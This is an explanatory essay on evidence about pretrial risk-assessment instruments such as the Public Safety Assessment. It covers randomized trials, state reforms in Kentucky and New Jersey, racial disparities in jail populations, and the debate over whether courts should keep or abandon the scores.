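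Which system is better also depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent rearrest, it favours the judge alone even if a mistaken release is almost three times as bad as unnecessary bail. If a mistaken release is much worse than that, the data don't show which system is better. The data never clearly favoured the PSA, even when the researchers treated one mistake as 100 times as bad as the other.

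This is a poor result for the PSA, but it reflects the county's grid as much as the scores. The grid recommended cash bail for 36% of people in the group without the PSA, while the judge set it for only 25%. A more lenient grid would have led to less unnecessary bail with the same scores. Kleinberg's simulation in New York compared a model with judges who released the same number of people, so its finding that an algorithm outperforms judges doesn't contradict the Dane County result.

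The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and bail. It too recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge imposed it. Far stronger models were available by 2026, but they would still have had only a short list of facts about each person's age, charges and record.

### Why did so little change?

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA did not separate people by risk very well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score.

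Second, the choice between a signature bond and cash bail hardly affected what people did. Using newer statistical methods, the researchers estimated that only about 5% of people would get into trouble on a signature bond but not with bail. The other 95% would behave the same way under either. If that is right, even a perfect score could not have helped much, because the judge's choice made so little difference.

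The 5% figure matters beyond the debate about risk scores because it suggests that cash bail itself prevents few crimes or missed court dates. But the figure depends on assumptions, including one in the 2020 paper that stricter bail never causes anyone to miss court or commit a crime. The paper acknowledges that people who struggle to raise the money might turn to crime, and the Harris County research on detention suggests that this is a real possibility.

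The judge's decisions also changed too little for the trial to detect an effect. Among 100 people with a rearrest score of 5, the PSA moved about 13 from a signature bond to cash bail. If bail prevented rearrest for 5% of those 13, that would be less than one person. A trial with about 2,200 people in each group can reliably detect only a difference of around 4 percentage points in rearrests. So Griffin and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect". The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

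### One judge, two kinds of case

Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the trial may also have misjudged how much the PSA would change decisions if the judge received it in every case. They say that one judge handled all the cases in the Dane County data they used, with and without the PSA, and that a judge's habits carry over from case to case. The usual analysis assumes instead that a report about one defendant affects only that defendant's case.

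A judge who wants to treat people consistently might ignore a report that arrives only half the time. Or the judge might learn from the reports which facts predict trouble and apply that lesson to cases without a report. Either way, the two groups would look more alike than if one judge always had the PSA and another never did.

Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the share of people who get bail by 30 percentage points, and that judges follow recommendations 20% of the time if they almost never see one, rising steadily to 60% if they see one in every case. In a trial where judges see a recommendation in half of their cases, they follow it 40% of the time, so the measured effect is 12 points (0.4 × 30). If the court then provides recommendations in every case, the effect is 18 points (0.6 × 30), so the trial's estimate would have been a third too low.

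The trial can instead overstate the effect of full adoption if a judge tires of high-risk warnings and follows fewer of them as they become more common. A judge may also stop trusting the warnings after learning that they are often wrong, though judges rarely find out quickly what happened after a bail hearing.

Imai and colleagues tested whether cases affected each other and found no significant evidence that they did. Their test shuffled the order of the cases with and without the PSA. Raji and Liu reply that shuffling doesn't change the overall share of cases with a PSA report, so the test can't detect a judge whose behaviour depends on that share.

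Raji and Liu propose assigning each judge to work with the score in all cases or in none. This would need many judges, because a study with only two might just compare a strict judge with a lenient one. In simulations based on the Dane County data, assigning judges this way changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges follow rules that Raji and Liu wrote, so the results show how large the error could be but don't measure its actual size.

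Dane County began providing the PSA in every eligible case four years before it received the final results. Its staff started printing the report for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The pandemic disrupted courts and jails within about two months, which makes it hard to measure the PSA's effect by comparing decisions before and after that date.

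### The trials in Utah and Iowa

In the Utah trial, which covered Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties, judges decided from files without a live hearing. Researchers assigned each defendant, rather than each case, to a group, so a person arrested three times was in the same group each time. *Triage Score* by Imai and colleagues analyzes 9,855 cases, one for each person.

The table shows the four combinations of recommendation and decision as shares of all cases in each group, and the share of people rearrested within two years.

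| Recommendation and decision | Share of cases without the PSA | Rearrested | Share of cases with the PSA | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 9.8% | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 14.0% | 46.1% | 14.8% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 17.4% | 5.6% | 15.9% |
| Release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 23.9% |

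"Released" here means release on recognizance, and some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

Judges set cash bail against a release recommendation in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it. These figures understate how often judges rejected release recommendations, because they include cases where the grid did not recommend release. When it did, judges set bail for about 80% of people without the PSA and 72% with it. Seeing the PSA changed some decisions, but judges who saw it still rejected most of its release recommendations.

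In Utah, the overall share of people released on recognizance rose from 18.3% to 23.6%, a larger change than in Dane County. The local grid was harsher than the judge in Dane County but far more lenient than the judges in Utah. The same PSA scores can therefore push decisions in opposite directions, depending on the local grid and how judges were already deciding.

Weighted by group size, the rearrest rates in the table average about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Utah judges released more people on recognizance with no clear increase in rearrests, which modestly favours the PSA. But the same judges handled both kinds of case, so Raji and Liu's objection applies here too.

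The lab also planned trials in Iowa, with two years of random assignment and two years of follow-up. Polk County started using the PSA in January 2018 and Linn County in July 2018. In their 2024 report on Dane County, Griffin and colleagues said they were still investigating whether their two explanations held in the other places and would report the combined results later.

### Recommendations as cover

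Evidence from Kentucky helps explain why judges follow recommendations. The state has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011 it began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants who scored below a cut-off. The economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score.

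Albright compared people on either side of the cut-off, before and after June 2011. The recommendation increased bail without money for lower-risk people by 50%, Albright reports, even though judges could already see the algorithm's risk rating for each defendant. This suggests that recommendations affect decisions not only by improving judges' forecasts.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges "cover" for lenient decisions, because they could say they had followed official advice if a release went badly. This would also explain why an accurate score might have little effect without a recommendation attached.

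Protection from blame is a plausible explanation, though not the only one. Judges may have paid little attention to the scores until the state told them how to use them, or they may have taken the recommendation as a statement of what legislators wanted. All three explanations predict more lenient decisions below the cut-off.

Kentucky judges still overrode many of the recommendations. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only 4. A 50% increase in bail without money is compatible with that 4-point rise, partly because some of the people who benefited would otherwise have paid their bail and been released.

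Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. In a 2019 study, the gap appeared among people with moderate scores. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same moderate score and a recommendation for release without money bail, but judges override the recommendation and set cash bail for 40 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white ones. Testing the instrument alone would not detect this disparity, because the scores and recommendations were the same for both groups.

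The gap does not prove that judges discriminated on purpose, though defendants have to pay the bail whatever its cause. People with the same score can face different charges, and if stricter judges happen to work in counties with more Black defendants, a statewide gap can appear even when each judge treats everyone alike.

### When do judges trust a score?

Fieldwork by the sociologist Sino Esthappan, reported in 2024, suggests that judges use scores selectively. They often deferred to the score when they thought a charge reflected poverty or addiction more than a threat to the public. In those cases they saw little risk to their own reputation. One judge described the job as calling "balls and strikes" instead of being a "social engineer".

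The judges were more sceptical of the instruments in cases involving charges such as rape or domestic violence, partly because they feared what would happen if they released someone who then hurt another person. They also thought the instruments weighed information badly for some crimes. In cases of violence against a partner, they believed even a defendant without a long record could be dangerous.

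That objection has some force against the PSA, which can't give the violence flag to a person with no record, whatever the charge. A judge who worries about a first arrest for choking a partner is considering something the score leaves out. Still, if judges follow the scores only when little is at stake, the scores will least affect the cases where detention is most likely.

Garrett, Monahan and Anne Metz surveyed Virginia judges about sentencing, where judges face a choice similar to the one in bail decisions. Virginia uses risk scores to identify people convicted of drug and property crimes who could safely avoid prison. Most judges agreed that sentences should take the risk of reoffending into account. But most also said that the available alternatives to prison were inadequate, and most opposed having to give written reasons when they did not use an alternative for a low-risk person.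 A judge may therefore believe a low score and still choose prison for lack of a suitable program. A judge at a bail hearing could face the same problem if the county has no supervision or treatment to offer.

Judges are probably right to override some scores. Kentucky's instrument counted lacking a permanent address as a sign of risk, but a Bail Project manager there told The Intercept that homeless clients came back to court when the organisation helped them. A judge who knew that a defendant had this help would have good reason to override the score.

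Most judges do not seem to override the algorithm well. In one study by economists, 90% of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at their own discretion, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events. Banning overrides would prevent the bad ones, but also the good ones made by that 10%.

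## Did jails and racial gaps shrink where the instruments were adopted?

The randomized trials varied only whether the judge saw the score, but places that adopt a risk instrument usually change several things at once. On 1 January 2017, New Jersey nearly abolished money bail, let judges order preventive detention, set up a program to monitor people after release, put new deadlines on prosecutors and began using the PSA statewide. If its jail population fell after that date, the PSA might have caused much of the drop or none of it.

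The simplest measure of a reform's effect, a comparison of the years before and after it, is misleading if the numbers were already changing. Suppose a jail holds 1,200 people one year, 1,100 the next and 1,000 the year after. The county then adopts an instrument, and a year later the jail holds 900. The population fell by 100 after the reform, but it was already falling by 100 a year.

An interrupted time series deals with this by extending the old trend past the date of the reform and comparing that forecast with what happened. Here the forecast is 900, so the estimated effect is zero. The method still can't separate the effects of two changes that began on the same day. It also assumes that the old trend would have continued without the reform, and the pandemic disrupted courts and jails so badly that forecasts for 2020 onwards are of little use.

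### Kentucky

Kentucky comes closest to showing what happens when a whole state relies on risk scores. Its June 2011 law made the score a mandatory part of the bail decision and recommended release without money bail for people below the cut-off. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to find out what changed.

Even the 4-point rise in the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants didn't last. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways", and by the start of 2016 more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. If the rise in the release rate shrank by the same proportion, the law was by then keeping fewer than 2 additional defendants out of jail for every 100 in this group. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

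In Kentucky, missed court dates and new crimes before trial both rose. Some rise is almost inevitable when courts release more people, so this doesn't show that the scores were a poor guide to whom to release. But supporters had promised that scores would let courts release many more people without more crime. Kentucky's increase in releases was small and temporary, and crime rose somewhat.

After allowing for regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention. White defendants across the state did gain more than Black defendants after the law, which resembles the harm critics had predicted, but judges in rural, mostly white counties had changed their habits more than judges in the places where most Black defendants live.

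An invented example shows how this can happen. A rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, a city has 500 of each, and both release 60% of each group. The rural judges then raise their rate to 70% for both groups, while the city's rate stays the same. Across the two places, the release rate rises from 60% to 66% for white defendants but only to 62% for Black defendants, although no judge treats the two groups differently.

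Bail outcomes differ greatly between Kentucky counties. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* describes "an arbitrary system of justice based on location", in which people with low incomes are much more likely to stay in jail in some counties than in others.

Stevenson's adjustment is the right one for testing whether scores make a judge treat Black and white defendants less equally. But Black defendants in the city still benefited less, because their judges ignored a law that helped white defendants elsewhere. Stevenson's result is also consistent with Albright's finding that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, since judges may have treated those Black defendants more harshly before 2011 too.

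### New Jersey's jails

MDRC carried out the main independent evaluation of New Jersey's reform, funded by Arnold Ventures. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 1.8 million arrests from 2009 to 2017. The researchers used data up to June 2016 to forecast what 2017 would have looked like without the reform. They excluded the second half of 2016, when some counties were already testing parts of the reform and staff elsewhere were in training.

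The table gives their results for July 2017, six months in.

| | Forecast | Actual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 17,444 | 15,264 | −12.5% |
| Booked into jail | 3,445 | 3,573 | +3.7% |
| Held at least 3 days | 2,743 | 2,303 | −16% |
| Held at least 10 days | 1,804 | 1,150 | −36% |
| Held at least 30 days | 1,106 | 744 | −33% |

About as many people as expected went to jail (the 3.7% rise could be chance), but they got out sooner. Before the reform, a person facing a complaint-warrant who had the money could pay bail at the police station and avoid jail. The reform ended that option, and people waited in jail for a hearing for 29 hours on average. But many people who could not have paid bail spent several weeks less in jail.

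The fall in arrests, which surprised the researchers, came mainly from minor public-order offences such as loitering, where arrests were 57% below the forecast. Officers may have made fewer of these arrests because of new paperwork and closer oversight. Newark's police had also agreed with the federal government to stop and frisk fewer people, but the results were similar when the researchers left out Newark's county.

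To separate the courts' effect from that of the police, Anderson and colleagues looked only at indictable charges, New Jersey's equivalent of felonies, because the number of those arrests had hardly changed. Among these defendants, 8.5% spent at least 30 days in jail, about a third below the forecast of 13.1%. This result, from a large court system that replaced money bail with a system built around risk scores, is the best evidence supporters have from any state.

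Another of the evaluation's figures is more dramatic and less reliable. By the end of the detention hearing, courts were holding 7.3% of people with indictable charges, against a forecast of 21.9%, which is a 67% reduction. But the forecast describes people who had not yet paid bail by their first appearance, and some of them would have found the money later. The 7.3% describes a final decision. (It is also far below the 18.1% detention rate that Koepke and Robinson reported for 2017, because it includes everyone whom police released on a summons.)

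### Before January and after May

Some of the change came before judges across the state had PSA scores. Arrests for minor offences started falling, and summonses started replacing warrants, several months before January 2017. WHYY's *N.J. officials finally release data on bail reform. Their conclusion?* reports the state's best-known figure, a 44% fall in the jail population between the end of 2015 and 2018. That period begins a full year before the reform took effect. Preparation for the reform may have contributed to the early changes, but they can't be attributed to scores that judges had not yet received.

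Some of the gains also faded quickly. By the end of 2017, the share of people with indictable charges who spent at least three days in jail was no longer clearly below the forecast, though the falls in longer stays had lasted. This was probably because, that spring, the judiciary added firearm offences and others to the list of charges that lead to a no-release recommendation, and the attorney general changed the advice to police.

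New Jersey's police also use the PSA. An officer considering a complaint-warrant first runs a preliminary score. Under the original guidelines, the officer could seek a warrant if either main score was 4 or higher, and in May 2017 the attorney general lowered this threshold to 3. Suppose the man arrested for theft had missed court three years ago instead of fourteen months ago, so that both his scores were 3. In April the guidelines would have favored a summons, and he would have gone home. In June the officer could have sought a warrant and he could have been jailed, even though his risk and the PSA's accuracy had not changed.

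The evaluation doesn't isolate the PSA's contribution in court either. For people arrested on warrants for indictable charges, the outcome of the first hearing matched the framework's recommendation in 63% of cases, was stricter in 24% and was more lenient in 13%. A match doesn't mean the judge followed the recommendation, since the judge in Dane County agreed with the local grid in 70% of cases without seeing it.

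Prosecutors caused most of the mismatches. In more than a third of them, the prosecutor asked for detention when the framework had not recommended it, and in about another third, the prosecutor declined to ask for detention when the framework had recommended it. Prosecutors' requests matter because judges often grant them. In 2024, judges granted 7,832 of 15,925 completed detention motions, or 49%, according to New Jersey Judiciary statistics. The Supreme Court of New Jersey lists almost the same share for the first half of 2025.

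### Who is in jail now?

The newest state report, which the New Jersey Judiciary released on 15 January 2026 (Lowrey, 2026, *NJ Courts Report Bail Reform Successes, COVID Snags*), covers the jails up to 2024. The Judiciary compares one October day in each year with the same day in 2012, when 1,547 people, 12% of everyone in the county jails, were there because of bail of $2,500 or less. Since 2020 that share has never exceeded 1.2%, and the number has stayed below 100.

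The reform's clearest success was in reducing the use of money bail. In 2017, courts set money bail as an initial condition only three times for people arrested on warrants. This success has little to do with prediction, because a state can stop setting bail at $2,500 without scoring defendants' risk.

The bail industry raises a fair question about who took those people's places. Jeff Clayton, who runs the American Bail Coalition, told WHYY that a fifth of defendants were now getting preventive detention and that nobody knew whether they were poor. Clayton's members lose business when states give up money bail, but the newest report does leave out income. It breaks down the jail population by charge, race and sex.

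The judiciary points out that about 80% of people in jail from 2022 to 2024 faced a serious charge or had been sentenced for one, and takes this as a sign that the jails hold the people most likely to fail if released. That doesn't follow, because the charge doesn't count toward the PSA's two main scores. The high share of serious charges may result more from the framework's lists of offences and from prosecutors' motions. Legislators have also kept changing those rules. A timeline that the New Jersey Judiciary gave the legislature for its 2027 budget shows a further change to detention for car theft in 2023, between the gun law of 2022 and the burglary law of 2024.

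### Missed court and rearrest in New Jersey

The state's early figures showed slight rises in rearrests and missed court dates after the reform. The jail population had fallen by far more, so most people who favour release would count this as a success, though anyone unwilling to accept any rise would not.

The later figures look worse. The state follows each released person until the case ends or until 31 October of the next year, whichever comes first.

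| Year of arrest | New indictable charge while on release | Cases finished by the cut-off | Court appearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 13.7–13.8% | 66–78% | 89–91% |
| 2020 | 20.3% | 47.7% | Over 97% |
| 2021 | 20.7% | 49.5% | Over 90% |
| 2022 | 20.5% | 53.6% | Over 90% |
| 2023 | 17.6% | 46.9% | Over 90% |

New charges rose by about half in 2020. The reform was three years old by then, so something else must have changed, most likely the wait for trial. New Jersey suspended jury trials for most of 2020, and people who wait longer have more time to get arrested.

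The longer wait could account for almost the whole rise. Suppose the chance of a new charge is the same every month, and 13.7% of people get one during the usual wait. If the wait becomes 50% longer, the share rises to 1 − 0.863^1.5, or 19.8%, even though nobody is more likely to offend in any given month. New laws on clearing criminal records probably raised the rate too, because they removed cases from the state's count, mostly those of people at lower risk.

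The explanation fits 2023 less well, because new charges fell to 17.6% although even fewer cases had finished by the cut-off. Serious new charges remained rare. In 2021 and 2022, 1.5% of released people faced a new charge for a gun crime or another of the most serious crimes, compared with 1% in 2023.

The PSA's old figures became too low in New Jersey, whereas Koepke and Robinson had claimed that old forecasts would be too high. In the PSA's development data, 55% of people with a rearrest score of 6 had a new arrest. The rate of new charges at that score in New Jersey was 58% for people arrested in 2021 and 66% for those arrested in 2023, and the reasons for the difference were unrelated to bail reform.

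Court appearance held up well. Remote hearings probably help explain the 97% in 2020, because people could appear by phone or video.

### Fewer Black people in jail, but a wider ratio

Whether a reform has reduced a racial gap depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose a county has equal numbers of Black and white residents, and its jail holds 600 Black people and 400 white people. If the county releases half of each group, the absolute disparity, which is the difference between the groups, falls from 200 people to 100. The relative disparity doesn't change, because Black residents are still 1.5 times as likely as white residents to be in jail.

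New Jersey's jail population fell sharply, but Black people still made up about 54% of it in 2018 and 2019, as they had in 2012. Their share rose to 60% in 2021, then fell to 58.8% in 2022, 57.4% in 2023 and 55.9% in 2024.

The table compares 2012 with 2022, when the jail population was at its highest since the pandemic began. The judiciary reported the 2022 total, and the 2012 total is calculated from its statement that 1,547 people made up 12% of the jail population. The rates use the state's 2020 population for both years. All figures are approximate.

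| | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People in jail | 12,900 | 9,340 |
| Black people in jail | 7,000 | 5,500 |
| Everyone else in jail | 5,900 | 3,800 |
| In jail per 100,000 Black residents | 490 | 390 |
| In jail per 100,000 other residents | 75 | 49 |
| Difference between the rates | 415 | 341 |
| Ratio of the rates | 6.5 | 8.0 |

About 1,500 fewer Black people were in jail, and the difference between the jail rate for Black people and the rate for everyone else narrowed. The ratio of the two rates rose, because the rate for everyone else fell by a larger percentage. By 2024 the ratio was down to about 7, still slightly above its 2012 level.

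The first result is important despite the second. Each of those 1,500 people matters whatever happened to white defendants, and a county could narrow the ratio just by jailing more white people. But anyone who adopted the PSA to make the system treat racial groups more equally has made little progress toward that goal.

MDRC's *New Jersey Criminal Justice Reform Advancing Racial Equity (NJ CARE) Study* reaches much the same conclusion by a better method. It covers nearly 900,000 arrests from 2014 to 2017 and uses a separate time series for Black and white people. Anderson, Wasserman and colleagues report in *Can Bail Reform Improve Racial Equity and Perceptions of Fairness* that after the reform, more people in both groups got a summons instead of a warrant, and both groups left jail sooner. Disparities that had been large before the reform did not shrink meaningfully. Former defendants nevertheless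 told the researchers that ending money bail had made the system fairer.

The study found the largest disparities at the start of the process, in arrests and jail bookings, and the state's figures show the same pattern. Black people are 15% of New Jersey's residents, but from 2020 to 2023 they were 44% to 45% of those facing a complaint and 52% to 54% of those facing a complaint-warrant. Most of the overrepresentation therefore exists before a judge sees a PSA report, and changing how judges use the scores could not remove it.

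The PSA may still affect that early stage, because police consult it before asking for a warrant. In 2017, Black people made up 47.9% of warrant cases, against a forecast of 42.9%, and people with a main score of 5 or 6 made up 48.4%, against a forecast of 33.5%. Officers seem to have moved lower-risk cases to summonses, leaving a smaller group with longer records and a higher share of Black defendants. If Black defendants have longer records partly because police arrest them more readily, using the score this way would carry that difference into the decision about who goes to jail. None of the New Jersey studies tests how much of the change came from the score.

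New Jersey's first three years don't support critics' warning that the instruments would make racial disparities worse. The higher Black share in 2020 and 2021 coincided with the pandemic. In an earlier report on the pandemic period, the New Jersey Judiciary admitted that some disparities had widened. The one-day counts can't show whether closed courts, police decisions or the detention rules caused this.

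### Mecklenburg County

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, adopted the PSA in 2014. It already used another risk instrument, so its results show the effect of a new instrument and new policies, not of introducing risk scores. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) studied the change and belongs to the same MDRC series as the New Jersey evaluation. The county released more defendants and saw no increase in missed court dates or new charges before trial, according to MDRC (2019).

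This is a better result than Kentucky's, and supporters can fairly cite it. But Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA, notes in its own summary that the favourable trend began before the county adopted the PSA, and that there was some evidence, though not robust, of more felony arrests in the year after release. MDRC's researchers suggested that adopting the PSA had helped by changing the court's culture to put more emphasis on release. If so, the PSA may have helped as much by prompting reform as by providing information.

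Detention fell equally for Black and white defendants. As in New Jersey, both groups benefited, but the relative gap between them remained.

### Reforms that relied less on risk

New York is a useful comparison because its judges are still not allowed to directly consider dangerousness or the risk of reoffending (Davis Vanguard, *New York Bail Reform Reduces Recidivism, Study Finds*, 2025). Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York’s Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026) describes a John Jay College report on the years 2018 to 2024, which found that judges set bail far less often and pretrial detention fell sharply after the state's reform took effect in January 2020. When judges did set bail, it was much less affordable than before, and racial disparities persisted.

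So a state can greatly reduce detention without asking judges to predict crime, which makes it harder to credit the PSA with New Jersey's results. New York's experience equally weakens the case for blaming the instruments for racial disparities, because the disparities persisted there too. But the New York study found more reoffending among high-risk people, and the law gave judges no direct way to treat them differently. A supporter of risk scores could reasonably cite this in their favor.

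The result was more troubling in Massachusetts, where the jail population has fallen since 2017 almost exclusively among white people, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. Its researchers, who studied the state's efforts to make judges consider what a defendant can afford, noted that a decline in criminal cases may explain part of the fall. Like New Jersey between 2012 and 2022, Massachusetts ended up with a smaller jail population and a larger relative racial gap, but in Massachusetts Black people saw hardly any of the benefit.

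### Explaining a gap or closing it

Hamilton's *Modelling Pretrial Detention* examines which defendants stay in jail, using records of more than 55,000 people booked into jail in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and uses the PSA. It counts people as detained whether a judge refused to release them or they couldn't pay. Its statistical model starts with race, ethnicity and sex, then adds legal factors such as the judge's bail decision, and then the PSA results. This tests whether differences between groups shrink once the model accounts for these factors, and whether people with higher scores are more likely to stay in jail.

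This design can identify factors associated with a disparity, but it can't show that the PSA reduced or caused one, because it doesn't compare the county's outcomes with what they would have been without the PSA. The county's chief judge had also ordered judges to rely less on money bail, so, as in New Jersey, the PSA's effects are hard to separate from those of other bail reforms.

Even a clear result from such a model would be open to dispute. Suppose a court jails 40% of people with high scores and 10% of people with low scores, whatever their race. If half of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have high scores, the court jails 25% of Black defendants and 19% of white defendants. When the scores are added to the model, the effect of race disappears. A supporter would conclude that judges treat people with the same risk equally. A critic would reply that the 6-point gap remains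 and that the scores are now used to justify it. The model can't show whether the scores are reliable enough to do so.

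## Should courts keep, repair or abandon the instruments?

In 2017 the main public defender organisations and the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group, supported risk instruments. By the end of 2020 the institute wanted courts to stop using them, and the defender organisations left the choice to local defence lawyers and the communities affected. Californians had also voted down a law that would have made the instruments compulsory.

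### How reformers fell out

On 30 July 2018, a coalition of civil rights, digital justice and community groups published a shared statement against the instruments. The groups wanted to end money bail but objected to courts replacing it with scores, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. Koepke and Robinson helped to develop the statement. They count over 110 signatories in their follow-up to *Danger Ahead*, *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Robinson and Koepke, 2019).

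The next day, the PSA's funder, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), responded that it shared several of the coalition's goals, such as limiting detention and opening the instruments to scrutiny, but still thought the scores valuable. Researchers were also divided. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle report in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* that 27 researchers, from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton, signed a statement that the instruments have serious technical flaws.

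The Pretrial Justice Institute's change of mind mattered more because it had encouraged courts to adopt the instruments. It had expected that scores, together with an end to money bonds, would reduce jail populations. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), the institute wrote that some places had released many more people and many others had not, and that racial disparities persisted in both groups. It had always opposed using scores to decide on detention, and now it also opposed using them to set curfews, check-ins or electronic monitoring.

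Disparities that persist after a court adopts scores are not necessarily caused by the scores, since disparities also persisted after New York's reform. The institute is more convincing when it says that places succeeded because their officials were committed to releasing people. In Kentucky, where many judges lacked that commitment, the scores made little lasting difference.

In November 2020 the institute published a longer case for abolition. The researchers James Austin, Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan replied with an open letter that eighteen others endorsed. The Utah Judicial Council's *Standing Committee on Pretrial Release and Supervision Meeting Agenda* (2021) reprints both because a Utah committee had to consider them in its annual review of the PSA.

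The letter accepts most of the institute's goals, including a narrow use of detention and more help for defendants. It argues that abolishing the instruments would not serve those goals, because judges would still assess risk from the same records, but less visibly. The institute had already conceded in its own paper that subjective judgments of the same facts would reproduce the same biases "in a less transparent manner".

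The letter unfairly says that the institute based its claim of racial bias solely on ProPublica's study of COMPAS. The November paper doesn't cite ProPublica. It relies on the New York City study described earlier and on research into arrests, charging and sentencing.

The people who signed the letter did not all want the same thing. Sandra Mayson, who had argued that prediction itself reproduces past inequality, signed it. Christopher Slobogin also signed it, although he thinks that scores should usually replace judicial decision-making and the letter says that they should not.

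### California's referendum

California Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) in August 2018. The law would have abolished cash bail and required every county to use a validated risk instrument, according to California Policy Lab's *Proposition 25’s Predicted Impact in San Francisco and Sonoma Counties*. KQED reported that most people arrested for misdemeanours would have gone home automatically and people accused of violent crimes would have stayed in jail. Those accused of less serious felonies could have argued for release before a judge, who would have had a risk score as advice.

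The bail industry collected enough signatures to suspend the law until a November 2020 referendum, Proposition 25. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state Democratic Party and several labour unions supported the law. Bail companies opposed it because it threatened their business. The NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California also opposed it, although both wanted to end cash bail. LAist's *Prop 25 Fails* explains that the two groups feared racial bias in the scores. The ACLU's Northern California branch stayed neutral, according to HuffPost.

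Human Rights Watch (2020) objected to the power SB 10 would give judges as much as to the algorithm. It said that judges would have "nearly unlimited discretion" to order preventive detention and that probation departments' supervision would extend to people merely accused of crimes. Distrusting predictions by both formulas and judges is consistent only for someone who wants fixed rules to decide most cases.

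EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) reports that 56% of voters rejected the law. The result is weak evidence of what Californians thought of risk scores, because a voter could have opposed the law to keep cash bail, to end it without algorithms, or to avoid the expense. The state's Legislative Analyst had estimated new costs of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, against tens of millions saved on jails.

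Desmarais and colleagues complain that reforms built on the instruments have failed because of concerns that lack scientific support. That is at most a partial explanation in California, where the bail bond industry paid to put the question on the ballot. The vote didn't remove the scores. Counties remained free to use them, and a 2019 survey that the Pretrial Justice Institute cites lists 45 county instruments in the state, only two of them the PSA. The progressive opponents had defeated the mandate and were left with both cash bail and the scores, though a separate court ruling required judges to consider what a defendant could afford.

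### What is the best argument for abandoning them?

The Bail Project wants courts to stop using the instruments. Some of its arguments repeat those of earlier critics, such as that missing court because of a missed bus is different from fleeing the state. It adds that a busy judge who has a score is tempted to skip the hearing at which someone would have to produce evidence of danger. It also points out that a past conviction for marijuana possession can still raise a person's score after the state legalises the drug.

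The Bail Project's *On Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools (Algorithms)* also claims more than its evidence supports. It says the scores lead courts to jail Black people at higher rates "simply because they are Black", and cites ProPublica. But ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later offending and did not measure whether the scores changed anyone's bail.

The Pretrial Justice Institute's November paper contains a better argument, which would apply even to an unbiased score. A score is useful only if it leads a court to do something that works. The institute found little research showing that supervision, drug tests or electronic monitors improve attendance or safety, and none that matched particular conditions to particular scores. Court reminders work, but a county can send those to everyone. A court therefore has little reason to score people unless it has a proven treatment to ration.

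A supporter can answer that a low score may protect a defendant from conditions that a nervous judge would otherwise impose. Detention also works in the narrow sense that a person in jail can't commit crimes outside it. The institute accepts that courts will detain some people, so someone has to predict who is dangerous.

Robinson and Koepke give a more practical reason. They fear that a county will spend its limited money and political attention on adopting a risk score instead of on changes that would release more people. A validation study can't easily refute this concern, because it is about the changes the county didn't make.

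### Release by rule

The obvious objection to abandonment is that judges would go back to guessing. Robinson and Koepke answer it with rules that leave judges much less to guess about. Under the system they describe, what happens to an arrested person depends mainly on the charge:

- For broad classes of charge, such as misdemeanours, release is automatic.
- For most other charges, the court presumes release without conditions. A judge who wants to impose a curfew or a monitor must hold a hearing, name the specific risk, and find that nothing less restrictive would deal with it. The defendant doesn't pay for the monitor.
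- For a short list of serious charges, a prosecutor can ask for detention. The defendant gets a lawyer, access to the evidence and the right to cross-examine witnesses. The prosecutor might have to prove, for instance, that the defendant made a credible threat against a particular person.

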